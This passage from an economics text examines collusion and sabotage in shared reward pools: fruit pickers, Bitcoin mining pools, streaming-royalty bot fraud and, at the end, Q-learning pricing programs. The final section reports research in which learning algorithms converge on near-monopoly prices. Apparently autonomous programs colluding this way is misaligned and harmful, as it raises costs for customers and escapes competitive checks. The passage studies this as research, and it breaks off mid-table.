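Bandiera and colleagues asked each worker to name five friends on the farm. Because the crews changed daily, the researchers could compare the same person's output with and without friends nearby. Under relative pay, workers picked less when friends made up more of the crew, especially in small crews. According to *Working with Pay Pals*, an account of the research from Rasul's university, Chicago Booth, moving a worker from a crew with no friends to one with all five cut their output by an average of 21%. Under piece rates, friends made no difference. If workers had been chatting instead of picking, output should have fallen under both schemes.

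Two motives could explain the friendship result. Workers may care more about their friends' pay, and they may also have more to lose if a friend is annoyed with them. Rasul told Chicago Booth that the slowdown could reflect either altruism or a fear of being ostracised for working hard, and he classed the second as collusion.

The 2005 paper separates these explanations by using a second type of fruit, which grew on tall, dense bushes. Pickers of the first fruit could see how much their neighbours were picking, but the bushes hid pickers of the second fruit from each other. The pay formula was the same, so a fast picker lowered everyone else's pay just as much. Someone who held back purely out of kindness should have held back behind the bushes as well, but relative pay reduced output only where workers could watch one another.

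This is strong evidence against pure altruism. It also makes a seasonal explanation less plausible, because generally better picking conditions should have raised output of both fruits. It is weaker evidence of punishment, because some people hold back only if they can see others doing the same, and they too would work normally behind a tall bush. The two crops may also differ in other ways, such as how much extra effort speeds up picking. *Do People Who Care About Others Cooperate More?* (Hernandez, Minor and Sisak, 2015) interprets the result as showing that monitoring, not concern for others, kept output down.

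The pickers' restraint was probably at least partly collusion. They held back where colleagues could see how hard they were working and stopped holding back where colleagues could not, as one would expect if they feared a reaction. But the records cover kilos picked, not whether pickers shunned colleagues who worked hard.

### Why being able to see matters

In a field of 40 workers, a picker could hardly detect a fast coworker from their own pay, because one person picking 20% more lowers the rate per kilo by half a percent. Ordinary changes in the condition of a field affected output far more than that. Workers who can see the next row can tell who is picking fast.

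Knowing who stopped holding back also lets pickers punish that person alone. Pickers who ate and socialised together could be unfriendly to one person with almost no harm to themselves, whereas a return to all-out competition would have hurt everyone. This may explain how a group of 40 managed to hold back when laboratory groups of three did not.

However, seeing what others do isn't enough on its own to make people hold back. Laboratory groups that could see each member's spending still failed to do so. But their members were anonymous, could not talk and knew which round was the last, whereas the pickers had no warning of when relative pay would end.

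The experiment by Hernandez and colleagues shows how much communication can matter. They put students in groups of three under a pay rule modelled on the farm's, equivalent to a pool of 45 with a cost of 1 per unit of effort. Effort could range from 1 to 12, and the one-round equilibrium was 10. Each round had a 95% chance of being followed by another, which in theory was more than enough to sustain an effort of 1. All students saw their partners' choices after each round, but only half the groups could send messages.

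Without messages, effort averaged about 9.7 and only one of 21 groups finished at the minimum. With messages, average effort was about 6 units lower. In 13 of the 21 groups that could talk, somebody proposed that everyone choose the minimum. A few groups instead had one member choose 12 while the others chose 1, and took turns being the high earner.

Before the contest, the students divided tokens between themselves and others, and Hernandez and colleagues classed those who never gave any away as selfish. When nobody could talk, the more generous students put in about 15% less effort than the selfish ones, a much smaller reduction than messages produced. When they could talk, selfish students were 2.7 times as likely to lead their group to the minimum. That makes sense, because a selfish person gains from a slowdown as much as anyone does. But few students were classed as selfish, and under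 a looser definition the difference in leadership shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

The students could not ostracise each other after the session, so a verbal agreement they could check was often enough without that threat. Every group could see its members' choices, so the experiment did not test whether talk alone would have worked. On the farm, pickers could presumably talk whichever fruit they were picking, but they still worked at full speed when tall bushes hid them from each other.

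### How the restraint developed

Other things equal, productivity on the farm fell gradually during the weeks of relative pay and stopped falling after the switch to piece rates. In *The Evolution of Cooperative Norms* (2006), the same economists found that workers held back more the longer they or their colleagues had been paid relative to one another. New arrivals disrupted this restraint only briefly before adopting it themselves. Experience and new arrivals had no such effects under piece rates.

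Newcomers threatened restraint less than they do in the model with free entry, because each one enlarged the pool and managers decided how many people to hire. They still had to learn to pick slowly, apparently from more experienced pickers. A payer who tests a shared pool for a week or two could therefore see good output and miss the decline that follows.

Workers who are compared with one another sometimes compete instead of holding back. In *Team Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2012) report a later experiment in which fruit pickers chose their own teams. Publishing a ranking of the teams reduced productivity by 14%, but adding a cash prize for the best team raised it by 24%. Both changes also made workers more likely to team up with people of similar ability instead of with their friends. Unlike the 2002 formula, the prize went to a single winner and the rivals were whole teams,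 so the experiment cannot show which difference made people compete.

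## Bitcoin mining and its reward pools

Anyone with suitable machines can mine Bitcoin, and most miners don't know one another. Working in a closed crew and sharing living quarters helped the fruit pickers hold back, but miners have neither condition. The reward miners compete for stays almost the same however hard they work.

### How mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central issuer. Its public record of payments grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes, and miners compete to add the next block. A miner feeds the block's data into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. If the number is below a target, the miner publishes the block and collects the reward. Otherwise, it changes a few characters of the input and tries again. Because mining is repeated guessing, a miner's chance of winning the next block equals its fraction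 of all miners' computing power, as Eyal (2014) explains in *The Miner's Dilemma*.

Each block is therefore a lottery contest in which computing power is the effort. Over thousands of blocks the luck averages out, and miners earn close to what they would in a share contest. The reward is 3.125 new bitcoins per block, or about 450 a day across the network. Miners also collect transaction fees, but these added only 0.61% to the reward in late November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). The pool is nearly fixed in bitcoins, although its dollar value moves with bitcoin's price.

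After every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, the Bitcoin software changes the target to bring the average back to ten minutes per block. If blocks have come too quickly, it raises the difficulty, a measure of how many guesses a block takes.

Suppose one miner has 1 of the network's 100 units of computing power and earns 4.5 bitcoins a day. Newcomers then add another 100 units. The miner's chance of winning any given block halves, but blocks now arrive every five minutes, so the miner still earns 4.5 a day. A week later the network completes its 2,016 blocks, the difficulty doubles and the miner's income drops to 2.25. If the existing miners had all doubled their power instead, each would have earned the same as before, with twice the electricity bill.

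Real changes are usually smaller. On 27 November 2026 the difficulty rose by 7.61%, and BTC Mining Markets calculated that this cut the income from each unit of computing power by 7.08%.

Bitcoin's users jointly fund the reward, because new coins dilute the value of existing ones, and in return they get security. Extra computing power adds to that security but doesn't process more payments. It makes the record harder to take over, since anyone with more than half of the power could ignore other miners' blocks and decide which payments go through.

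### Which miners stay

Miners pay very different prices for electricity and equipment. *Tullock Contests in the Wild* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2025) presents Nick Arnosti and Matthew Weinberg's formula for how these costs determine each miner's share. A miner with cost cᵢ per unit of computing power has a fraction 1 − cᵢ/c* of the total power, where c* is the cutoff that makes the fractions add up to one. Miners with costs above c* do not mine.

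Small differences in cost can produce large differences in mining power. If miners' costs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, the cutoff is about 0.88 and only seven miners take part, however many others could join. The miner with the lowest costs has 43% of the power and the seventh has 0.6%. More generally, a miner whose costs are 20% below those of the least efficient active miner must have at least 20% of the power.

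When the price of bitcoin falls, the same coins pay for less electricity and some miners leave. Mining difficulty fell by about 20% between October 2025 and June 2026, then recovered more than half of the loss by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) attributes the fall to poor returns and describes mining companies redirecting their electricity to AI data centres.

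### Why divide the reward in proportion?

Bitcoin could in principle use another rule. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, take each miner's computing power as given and ask which ways of dividing a block's reward have four properties:

- Symmetry: payments depend on how much power each miner has, and not on who the miners are.
- Budget balance: the payments add up to the whole reward.
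- Proofness against false identities, or Sybil-proofness: no miner can raise its total payment by splitting its power among several accounts.
- Proofness against collusion: miners cannot all gain by merging into one and dividing the payment among themselves according to power.

They prove that only the proportional rule has all four, provided that miners care only about their average payment. Two other rules show what can go wrong. Suppose three miners have 2, 1 and 1 units of power and the reward is 100:

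| Reward divided by | Payments | Profitable manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 50, 25, 25 | None |
| Square of power | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | The two small miners merge and get 50 together instead of 33.3 |
| Square root of power | 41.4, 29.3, 29.3 | The large miner splits into two accounts and gets 50 |

The proof uses the same two manipulations. If four miners have one unit each, symmetry and budget balance mean the rule must pay each of them 25. Suppose instead that three miners have 2, 1 and 1 units. If the rule paid the large miner more than 50, two of the four one-unit miners in the first case could merge and earn more than 25 each. If it paid the large miner less than 50, that miner could split into two one-unit accounts and collect 50. The large miner must therefore receive exactly 50, and the other two divide the rest equally. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to one more large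 miner at a time until it covers every combination.

False identities are a problem for any payer that cannot check who is behind an account. In Boudreau and Shunda's model, a participation bonus can make collusion harder, but someone with a hundred accounts would collect a hundred bonuses.

In the theorem, collusion means only that miners merge and share their payment for a single block, when each miner's power is already settled. Power costs nothing in the model, so miners have no reason to cut it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out miners agreeing to reduce their power together. Budget balance makes such an agreement attractive, because the payer must hand over the whole reward however little power it gets.

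More rules are possible if the payer may keep part of the reward. Chen and colleagues show that the payer can then pay out a larger fraction as total power rises, and still divide that amount in proportion to each miner's power, without giving miners a reason to split or merge. Under such a rule, if all miners cut their power, they would lose some income.

The result also changes if miners dislike risk. Two miners who each have a small chance of winning a whole block would then rather merge and share whatever they win. Chen and colleagues prove that no symmetric rule that resists false identities and gives the whole reward to one winner can prevent this, unless it pays nobody. Paying every miner its exact fraction of each block would solve the problem. Bitcoin doesn't do this, so most miners join groups that do something similar.

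### Newer contests of the same kind

Designers of other blockchains have used the proportional rule because it resists false identities and allows several winners. Garimidi and colleagues give Ethereum as an example. The participants who add blocks to Ethereum, called validators, lock up coins instead of running mining machines. A validator's chance of adding the next block is its share of all the coins locked up. Locking up coins costs a validator the return those coins could have earned elsewhere. Validators who can earn more from choosing the order of transactions lock up more coins. If at least ten validators are 90% as good at this as the best one, none will hold more than about 17.5% of the locked coins.

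Most validators now let specialist builders assemble their blocks, and the builders bid for the right in an auction. Three builders produced 96% of Ethereum's blocks when Garimidi and colleagues wrote. One proposal would replace the auction with a lottery in which builders buy as many tickets as they like, so that the strongest builder no longer wins every time. This loses some efficiency, but in equilibrium the lottery achieves at least three quarters of the greatest possible value.

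Another proposal is for customers who want proof that a computer carried out a calculation correctly. Suppliers would pay non-refundable bids, the system would choose one supplier with probability proportional to its bid, and the winner would receive a set fee for delivering the proof. If the suppliers all agreed to bid almost nothing, the customer would still get the same proof for the same fee, because the bids only determine who produces it. The customer can also check the proof with little computation, while checking is much harder for networks that pay for judged AI work.

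### Mining pools

A small miner working alone might wait years to find a block. Miners therefore form mining pools, groups that share the reward whenever a member finds a block. "Pool" here refers to the group of miners rather than the money divided in a share contest, though many mining pools also divide a pool of money in that sense.

A mining pool's manager measures each member's work by setting a target easier than Bitcoin's own and counting the guesses that meet it, called partial solutions. Occasionally a partial solution also meets Bitcoin's target, which makes it a full solution and gives the pool a block. Members are scored on partial solutions, but the pool earns money only from full ones. A member's score therefore reflects their contribution to the pool's earnings only if they submit every solution they find.

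A few mining pools produce most blocks. Over about a week in early October 2026, Foundry USA found 26.6% of them, AntPool 21.0% and F2Pool 16.4%, according to Hashrate Index. These shares vary considerably. Around mid-May, Foundry had 31.6%, AntPool 15.3% and F2Pool 11.4%, according to Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* reports that the top three together had 58% over one month in mid-2026.

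Much of this power belongs to members, who can leave. In June 2014 one mining pool, GHash.IO, produced over half of the blocks for a day. After complaints from other Bitcoin users, it shrank and promised to stay below half.

### When members report late

A pool can divide each block's reward among its members in proportion to their partial solutions. Can, Hougaard and Pourpouneh (2021) derive this rule from fairness conditions in *On Reward Sharing in Blockchain Mining Pools*. However, Schrijvers, Bonneau and colleagues show in *Incentive Compatibility of Bitcoin Mining Pool Reward Functions* that the rule can reward a member for holding back a full solution.

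Suppose a member has half of a mining pool's computing power but has been unlucky, finding only one of the round's four partial solutions so far. That one is also a full solution, so reporting it now ends the round and pays the member 25% of the reward. If the member waits until the pool finds one more partial solution, it has an even chance of being the one to find it. Its payment would then be 40% if it does and 20% if it doesn't, an average of 30%.

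Waiting also delays the next round. If a full solution takes 1,000 partial solutions on average, one more partial solution is worth 0.05% of a reward to this member. By waiting, the member therefore gains 5% of a reward and loses 0.05%. The mining pool risks an outsider finding the block first. A member has no incentive to wait once it has at least its expected fraction of the partial solutions, and no member has an incentive by the time a round reaches 1,000 partial solutions.

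The simplest remedy is to pay members a fixed 1/1,000 of the reward for every partial solution. Members then gain nothing by waiting, but in a long unlucky round the manager owes more than the mining pool has earned. Several of the largest mining pools accept this risk. Hashrate Index lists AntPool, ViaBTC and SpiderPool as using variants of this pay-per-share method. Their members still face competition from the rest of the network, because the payment for a given amount of computing falls when the difficulty rises.

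Schrijvers and colleagues propose a rule that removes the incentive to wait without putting the manager at risk. In a round with 1,000 or fewer partial solutions, each one earns 1/1,000 of the reward, and whoever reports the full solution gets the remainder as a bonus. In longer rounds, members divide the reward in proportion to the partial solutions they reported. The member in the example would receive 99.7% for reporting immediately, and waiting for each further partial solution would reduce its bonus by more than it could expect to earn from that solution. However, in very short rounds one member receives almost the whole reward, and miners join pools to avoid depending on that kind of luck.

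### Sabotage between mining pools

A member can also submit its partial solutions as usual but throw away any full solution, a practice known as block withholding. The manager keeps paying the member for work that earns the pool nothing. A lone miner who does this loses some income, as does everyone else in the pool. Eyal shows that a mining pool can nevertheless profit by having some of its own machines join a rival pool and withhold blocks there.

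Take two mining pools, A and B, with 20% of the network's power each. Suppose an attacker moves a tenth of its machines into the other mining pool. Eyal's formulas give these percentages of the total reward, once the difficulty has adjusted:

| | A | B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 20.00 | 20.00 | 60.00 |
| Only A attacks | 20.22 | 18.55 | 61.22 |
| Both attack | 18.75 | 18.75 | 62.50 |

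A's infiltrators earn nearly as much as they would in A's own pool. Because they no longer produce blocks, the mining difficulty also falls, so A's other machines earn more. Once A attacks, B earns more by attacking back than by not attacking. If both choose the most profitable size of attack, each diverts about 11% of its mining power and earns 7% less than if neither had attacked.

Since the same mining pools interact every day, they could avoid this by threatening to retaliate. Eyal found few reports of such attacks in 2014 and suggested that the pools might have an open or tacit agreement. The small payoff may also explain why there were few reports. In this example, A gains about 1%, and only after the difficulty has adjusted; until then it loses income. Any agreement would be fragile because a manager can tell that full solutions are missing but can't easily tell who is withholding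 them, since even an honest small miner would seldom find one. *An Eye for an Eye* (2019) proposes a retaliation strategy that would deter attacks and restore cooperation if it broke down.

Restraint would help Bitcoin's users by keeping all the machines producing blocks. Eyal also saw a possible benefit if restraint broke down, because miners might move to smaller, private groups.

*SquirRL* (2019) put two learning programs in this game. They used deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method based on neural networks, and took turns adapting to each other's best strategy. After a million rounds, their strategies and rewards were within 0.01 of the equilibrium in which both attack. But each round was a separate game, so neither program could learn to punish one round's attack in a later round.

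### Switching machines off

If all miners permanently halved their computing power, they would earn the same coins after the next difficulty adjustment and use half the electricity. This would be a joint slowdown of the kind described in the theory, but new miners would be free to join, which would make it harder to sustain. In *Mind the Mining*, Goren and Spiegelman (2019) describe a related strategy that one miner can use alone, which they call smart mining. The miner repeatedly switches its machines off for one difficulty period and on for the next.

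A hypothetical miner has 20% of the network's computing power. The network pays out 100 in each period of 2,016 blocks, so the miner normally earns 20. It also spends 20, including 2 in fixed costs that it pays even when its machines are off.

While the miner's machines are off, the 2,016 blocks take 17.5 days instead of 14, and the miner earns nothing and pays 2.5 in fixed costs. The difficulty then falls by 20%, so when the miner switches its machines back on, the next 2,016 blocks take only 11.2 days. The miner earns its usual 20 in this shorter period and pays 16 in costs. Its profit over both periods is 1.5, compared with zero if it had mined all the time.

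The strategy is profitable when x(1 − x) > y, where x is the miner's fraction of total power and y is the fraction of its costs that is fixed. If 10% of costs are fixed, 12% of the power is enough. If more than 25% are fixed, no miner is large enough, because x(1 − x) never exceeds a quarter. Switching off only some machines relaxes the condition, but x must still be greater than y. Goren and Spiegelman assume that miners initially just break even. A miner that was already making a profit would lose more by switching off.

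A miner of the same size that never switched off would gain even more, breaking even in the first period and making 4 in the second. Each miner would therefore prefer somebody else to switch off. *Profit from Two Bitcoin Mining Tactics* (2020) finds the same free-rider problem in an example where one mining pool shuts down part of its power. Smart mining needs no threat of punishment, so it isn't collusion in the strict sense, but Bitcoin's users lose security much as they would under collusion. With a fifth of the power off, an attacker needs only a little over 40% of the usual total to control the record.

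Goren and Spiegelman's paper is purely theoretical, and there seems to be no documented case of smart mining on Bitcoin. Miners do switch machines off, but they may do so because they are losing money rather than as a strategy. For example, the difficulty fell by 9.13% in mid-November 2026, and CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining difficulty falls 9.13% to 134.8 trillion* (2026) links this drop to a falling bitcoin price.

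Miners may have another reason to pause if transaction fees replace most of the reward paid in new coins. A miner might then wait after each block until enough fees had built up to cover its electricity, as *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game* (2026) describes. Adding more machines to the network would make these pauses longer, according to a calculation in *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026). Fees are currently too small for this to matter much.

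The closest observed behaviour to smart mining is switching between coins. Bitcoin Cash, a currency that split from Bitcoin, can be mined with the same machines, and some miners moved to it whenever its difficulty was low and left when the difficulty rose. *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* (2019) shows this in data on mining pools' computing power. *Unstable Throughput* (Ilie, Werner and colleagues, 2020) traces cycles in the time between Bitcoin Cash blocks to the way its difficulty adjusted. These miners exploited the same delay in difficulty adjustment as smart miners would, but they kept their machines running.

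## Streaming royalties and automated listening

On a music service, the contribution is music that people want to hear, and the score is the number of plays. A program can play a song as easily as a fan can, so the service cannot check plays as reliably as Bitcoin's software can check how much work a miner has done.

Large services generally divide royalties pro rata. The service keeps a fixed cut of its revenue and divides the rest among artists by their fraction of all plays. Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, write the rule as

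payment to an artist = αn × (the artist's plays / everyone's plays)

where n is the number of subscribers, each paying a fee of 1, and α is the fraction of revenue that goes to artists.

### How fake plays move money

Suppose a service has 100 subscribers who each pay £10 a month, and it keeps 30% of that, leaving a pool of £700 for artists. Each subscriber plays 1,000 songs, and three artists receive 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 plays. They earn £350, £210 and £140. A fourth artist with no listeners then uses automated accounts (bots) to play their own songs 25,000 times. If the service still pays out £700 in total, the fourth artist collects a fifth of it, or £140, and the other three each lose 20% of their earnings, falling to £280, £168 and £112.

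If the bots need subscriptions, the pool grows slightly. Five bots cost the cheat £50 and raise the pool to £735, of which the cheat receives £147. The honest artists lose £112 between them. The cheat keeps £97 of that, and the other £15 goes to the service as its cut of the bots' fees. The immediate loss falls on the honest artists, though the service still has good reasons to fight fraud because it depends on artists and labels for its music. If the service paid a fixed amount per play, it would bear the loss itself.

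Inflating plays doesn't always take bots. The band Vulfpeck made an album of silent tracks and asked fans to stream it while they slept.

### The Michael Smith case

The best-documented fraud of this kind ran from about 2017 to 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs from a co-conspirator and inflated their plays on services such as Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time.

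Fortune (2024) reports the indictment's figures of about 661,000 plays a day and $1.2 million a year in royalties, or half a cent per play. Smith needed so many songs to avoid attention, because 661,000 plays a day of one unknown song would stand out at once. Spread over 100,000 songs, they come to fewer than seven plays a day each.

The bots' output later rose to 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). If 10,000 accounts shared those plays equally, each played about 270 songs a day, or more than 13 hours of three-minute songs. That is a lot, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that some real people have music on for most of their waking hours.

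When prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024, they put the royalties at over $10 million. Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to The Music Network. On 6 October 2026, a judge in New York sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. In *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, Cooke (2026) describes Smith's conviction as the first for streaming fraud in the United States.

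Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had no real effect on any artist, but the prosecution and industry groups disagreed. Ghosh and colleagues put annual streaming revenue at $27.6 billion in 2023, and the scheme's $1.2 million is about 0.004% of that. An artist earning $50,000 a year would therefore have lost a couple of dollars. But a very large number of artists each lost a little, and together they lost millions. When losses are spread this thinly, no single victim has much reason to investigate.

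### AI-generated uploads and what the services do about them

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most detailed figures. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks get only 1–3% of plays, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025.

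An upload that nobody plays takes nothing from the pool, so upload counts greatly overstate the effect of new tracks on royalties. If AI tracks had 2% of plays and 85% of those were fake, the fakes would make up 1.7% of all listening. Deezer excludes the fake plays it detects from royalties. If it paid for them, honest artists would lose about 1.7% of their income. Fake plays that Deezer fails to detect don't appear in its fraud figures. Deezer also licenses its AI-detection software to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise the problem.

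Some AI music does reach real listeners. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026). Genuine plays of these tracks reduce other artists' income too, but this is ordinary competition rather than fraud.

Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and plans to let users hide them from searches by the end of 2026. In July it announced that it would delete AI tracks promoted with fake plays or unplayed for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Spotify removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers*.

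At the end of 2023, Spotify also announced charges for artificial plays and a minimum for payment. A track now earns royalties only if it had at least 1,000 plays in the past year. The threshold limits how thinly a cheat can spread plays across tracks, but a large operation can easily meet it. The rate in Smith's indictment amounts to about 241 million plays a year, enough to give 241,000 songs 1,000 plays each on a single service.

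Yu (2026) shows in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* that requiring a minimum number of plays for royalties can increase fraud. If cheats already exceed the threshold, nothing changes. If it is slightly higher than the number of plays they would otherwise have, they may buy more fake plays to qualify, which leaves every artist worse off, including the cheats. A much higher threshold might stop them, but it would also exclude honest artists with small audiences.

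### Dividing each user's fee separately

The main alternative to pro-rata division is to split each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber plays. Under this rule, which the industry calls user-centric, a bot's plays affect only how its own fee is split. In the example, the cheat gets back £7 of each bot's £10 fee however many songs the bot plays, and so loses £3 per bot.

Ghosh and colleagues call a rule fraud-proof if nobody can profit by paying for fake users, and bribery-proof if changing a real user's listening can never shift more money than that user's fee. User-by-user division has both properties, and pro-rata division has neither. They also prove that under pro-rata division, finding the group of artists that would gain most from suspicious users is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

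They propose a compromise called ScaledUserProp. The service takes a larger cut from people who listen little and a smaller cut from people who listen a lot. What remains of each fee goes to the artists that person played, and no user can contribute more than the full fee. With five bots playing 5,000 songs each, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Honest artists receive | Cheat receives | Cheat's profit after fees | Service keeps |
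|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | £588 | £147 | £97 | £315 |
| ScaledUserProp | £685 | £50 | £0 | £315 |
| User-by-user | £700 | £35 | −£15 | £315 |

This protection depends on cheats paying for their accounts. A cheat with a stolen account could still collect £7 a month under user-by-user division, although playing more songs would not increase that amount.

User-by-user division also makes some plays worth far more than others. If one subscriber plays a single song all month and another plays 2,000, the first subscriber's play earns £7 and each of the second's earns about a third of a penny. Ghosh and colleagues prove that some inequality of this kind is unavoidable, because any rule that limits the ratio between the highest and lowest pay per play is neither fraud-proof nor bribery-proof. In tests on the listening histories of about 583,000 people, ScaledUserProp came closest to equal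 pay per play among the fraud-proof rules, except when the service paid out nearly all of its revenue.

Whether unequal pay per play is unfair depends on what the pool is supposed to reward. User-by-user division gives every subscriber equal weight, whereas pro-rata division gives every play equal weight, so heavy listeners decide where much of the money goes, including money from people who listen less. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, treat the two as opposite ends of one family of rules and favour user-by-user division.

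### How much fraud a pro-rata pool can take

Yu defends pro-rata division by arguing that services can detect the most blatant bots. In the example, an ordinary listener's 1,000 plays are worth £7 to artists and a bot costs £10, so a bot must make more than about 1,430 plays a month to be profitable. If the service can catch every bot that exceeds this number, cheating loses money and artists have no reason to try it.

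An artist with many real fans needs bots that each generate even more plays to profit from fraud, because fake plays also reduce the value of the artist's real ones. In Yu's model, the artists who cheat are therefore those with the fewest real listeners. The same effect limits total fraud, since each additional fake play earns less than the last.

This limit can be very high, although Yu finds it reassuring. If bots can make 5,000 plays each without detection and anyone can join in, the model allows up to 8.3 fake plays for every real one. That would take about 167 bots. Their owners would collect £1,667 and pay the same amount in subscriptions, so entry would eliminate their profit, as it does in the basic model of a single pool. The honest artists' income would fall from £700 to £200, and the service would keep the other £500 as its cut of the bots' fees.

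An agreement among artists to stop using bots to fake plays would be welcome, because the artists would earn more as a group and listeners would lose nothing. Newcomers could still undermine it by using bots.

Yu also considers dividing part of the money pro rata and the rest user by user. To make the 5,000-play bots unprofitable, the service could divide at most 11% of the money pro rata. If better detection held each bot to 2,000 plays, the limit would rise to 43%.

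### Choosing between several pools

So far everyone has competed for one pool, but creators on sites such as YouTube and TikTok can also choose which audience to compete for. *PPA-Game* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models this choice. Each topic has an audience of fixed size, and each creator has a quality weight for each topic. Creators who choose the same topic split its audience in proportion to their weights.

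Take two topics, cooking with an audience of 100 and travel with 70. Three creators, A, B and C, have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.4 in both. Suppose they all start in cooking and then move one at a time:

| Cooking | Travel | A's audience | B's audience | C's audience | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | nobody | 45.5 | 36.4 | 18.2 | C leaves for travel |
| A, B | C | 55.6 | 44.4 | 70.0 | B follows |
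| A | B, C | 100.0 | 46.7 | 23.3 | C returns to cooking |
| A, C | B | 71.4 | 70.0 | 28.6 | None |

The last allocation is a Nash equilibrium. C would like to have travel to itself, but once B is there, C does better with a small share of the bigger audience. In a second equilibrium, A takes travel, and B and C share cooking. C does better, with 33.3, while A and B do slightly worse.

Crowding can also leave an audience with no creators. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, three topics have audiences of 60, 40 and 20, and the creators' weights are 1, 3/8 and 1/4. One equilibrium has a creator in each topic. In another, the strongest creator has the audience of 40, and the other two share the audience of 60, getting 36 and 24. Neither of those two would gain by moving to the empty topic, which has an audience of only 20. Xu and colleagues prove that with three creators and three topics,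 every equilibrium reaches at least 60% of the largest possible total audience.

An equilibrium is certain to exist if any one of these conditions holds:

- Each creator has the same weight in every topic, as in both examples.
- All creators within a topic have equal weights.
- All topics have audiences of the same size.
- The topics' audiences differ enormously. With three creators and a lowest weight of 0.4, each audience would have to be more than 7.5 times the next largest.

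Without these conditions, creators can keep changing their choices in response to one another indefinitely. Xu and colleagues give an example with seven creators and four topics in which four of the creators make eight moves, each profitable when made, and end up where they began. Such cases seem rare. Of 20 million randomly generated games with 10 to 100 creators and as many topics, only one had no equilibrium.

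Real creators don't know the audience sizes in advance, so Xu and colleagues also designed a learning algorithm. Each creator first tries every topic several times to estimate its audience, then alternates between searching and staying on one topic. During a search, a satisfied creator usually keeps its topic but occasionally tries another. After two disappointing rounds in a row, it starts choosing at random and is more likely to settle on a topic where its audience is large. After the search, it spends a long stretch on the topic it chose most often while satisfied. Each stretch is twice as long as the previous one.

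If an equilibrium exists and every creator follows this procedure, they eventually spend almost all their time in the equilibrium with the largest total audience. A creator's regret is the audience it loses by not choosing its best topic each round, given what the others chose. Over T rounds, average regret grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of T. In simulations of three million rounds, with either three creators and five topics or five creators and three topics, regret levelled off, while it kept growing steadily under three older algorithms designed for different games.

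These results require all creators to use the same algorithm, audiences to stay the same on average, and each creator to see its topic's total audience. In the simulations, the length of the first phase also depended on how close the game was to having a different equilibrium, which real creators wouldn't know. Because creators in the model choose only where to compete and not how hard, it cannot show whether they would learn to hold back together.

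## Price-setting algorithms that learn to charge more

Most research on whether learning programs collude concerns firms that set prices. A high price corresponds to low effort in a reward pool, but only approximately when firms choose prices instead of quantities.

### Two programs and fifteen prices

The best-known experiment comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated a market in which two Q-learning programs each sell one product that costs 1 to make. Customers buy one of the two products or nothing, and firm 1's sales are

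q₁ = e^((2−p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2−p₁)/0.25) + e^((2−p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Under this formula, known as logit demand, a price cut attracts some of the rival's customers but not all of them.

In the one-round Nash equilibrium, both firms charge 1.473 and earn 0.223 each. Their joint profit is highest at the monopoly price of 1.925, where each earns 0.337. If one firm then cuts its price to about 1.66, it earns 0.412 and its rival earns 0.200.

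Cheating gains an agent less here than in a pool. It raises the agent's profit by 22% for one round, whereas breaking a complete slowdown between two agents roughly doubles profit. A threat to return permanently to the Nash price therefore prevents cheating if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.4, compared with 0.67 in a share contest. The programs had a δ of 0.95, well above both thresholds.

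Each program chose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It based its choice on both firms' prices from the previous period, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Its table had one entry for each price in each situation, or 3,375 in total. It updated the table by the usual Q-learning rule, with a learning rate of 0.15 in the main experiment.

At first the programs chose every price at random. The chance of a random choice then fell gradually, to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues ended a run once neither program's top-rated price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. Runs lasted from about 400,000 periods to several million, depending on how much the programs experimented.

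To measure the outcome, they used the profit gain, which is 0% at the Nash profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. In 1,000 runs the average gain was 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. Changing the market had a larger effect:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Two firms, one with its cost halved | 76% |
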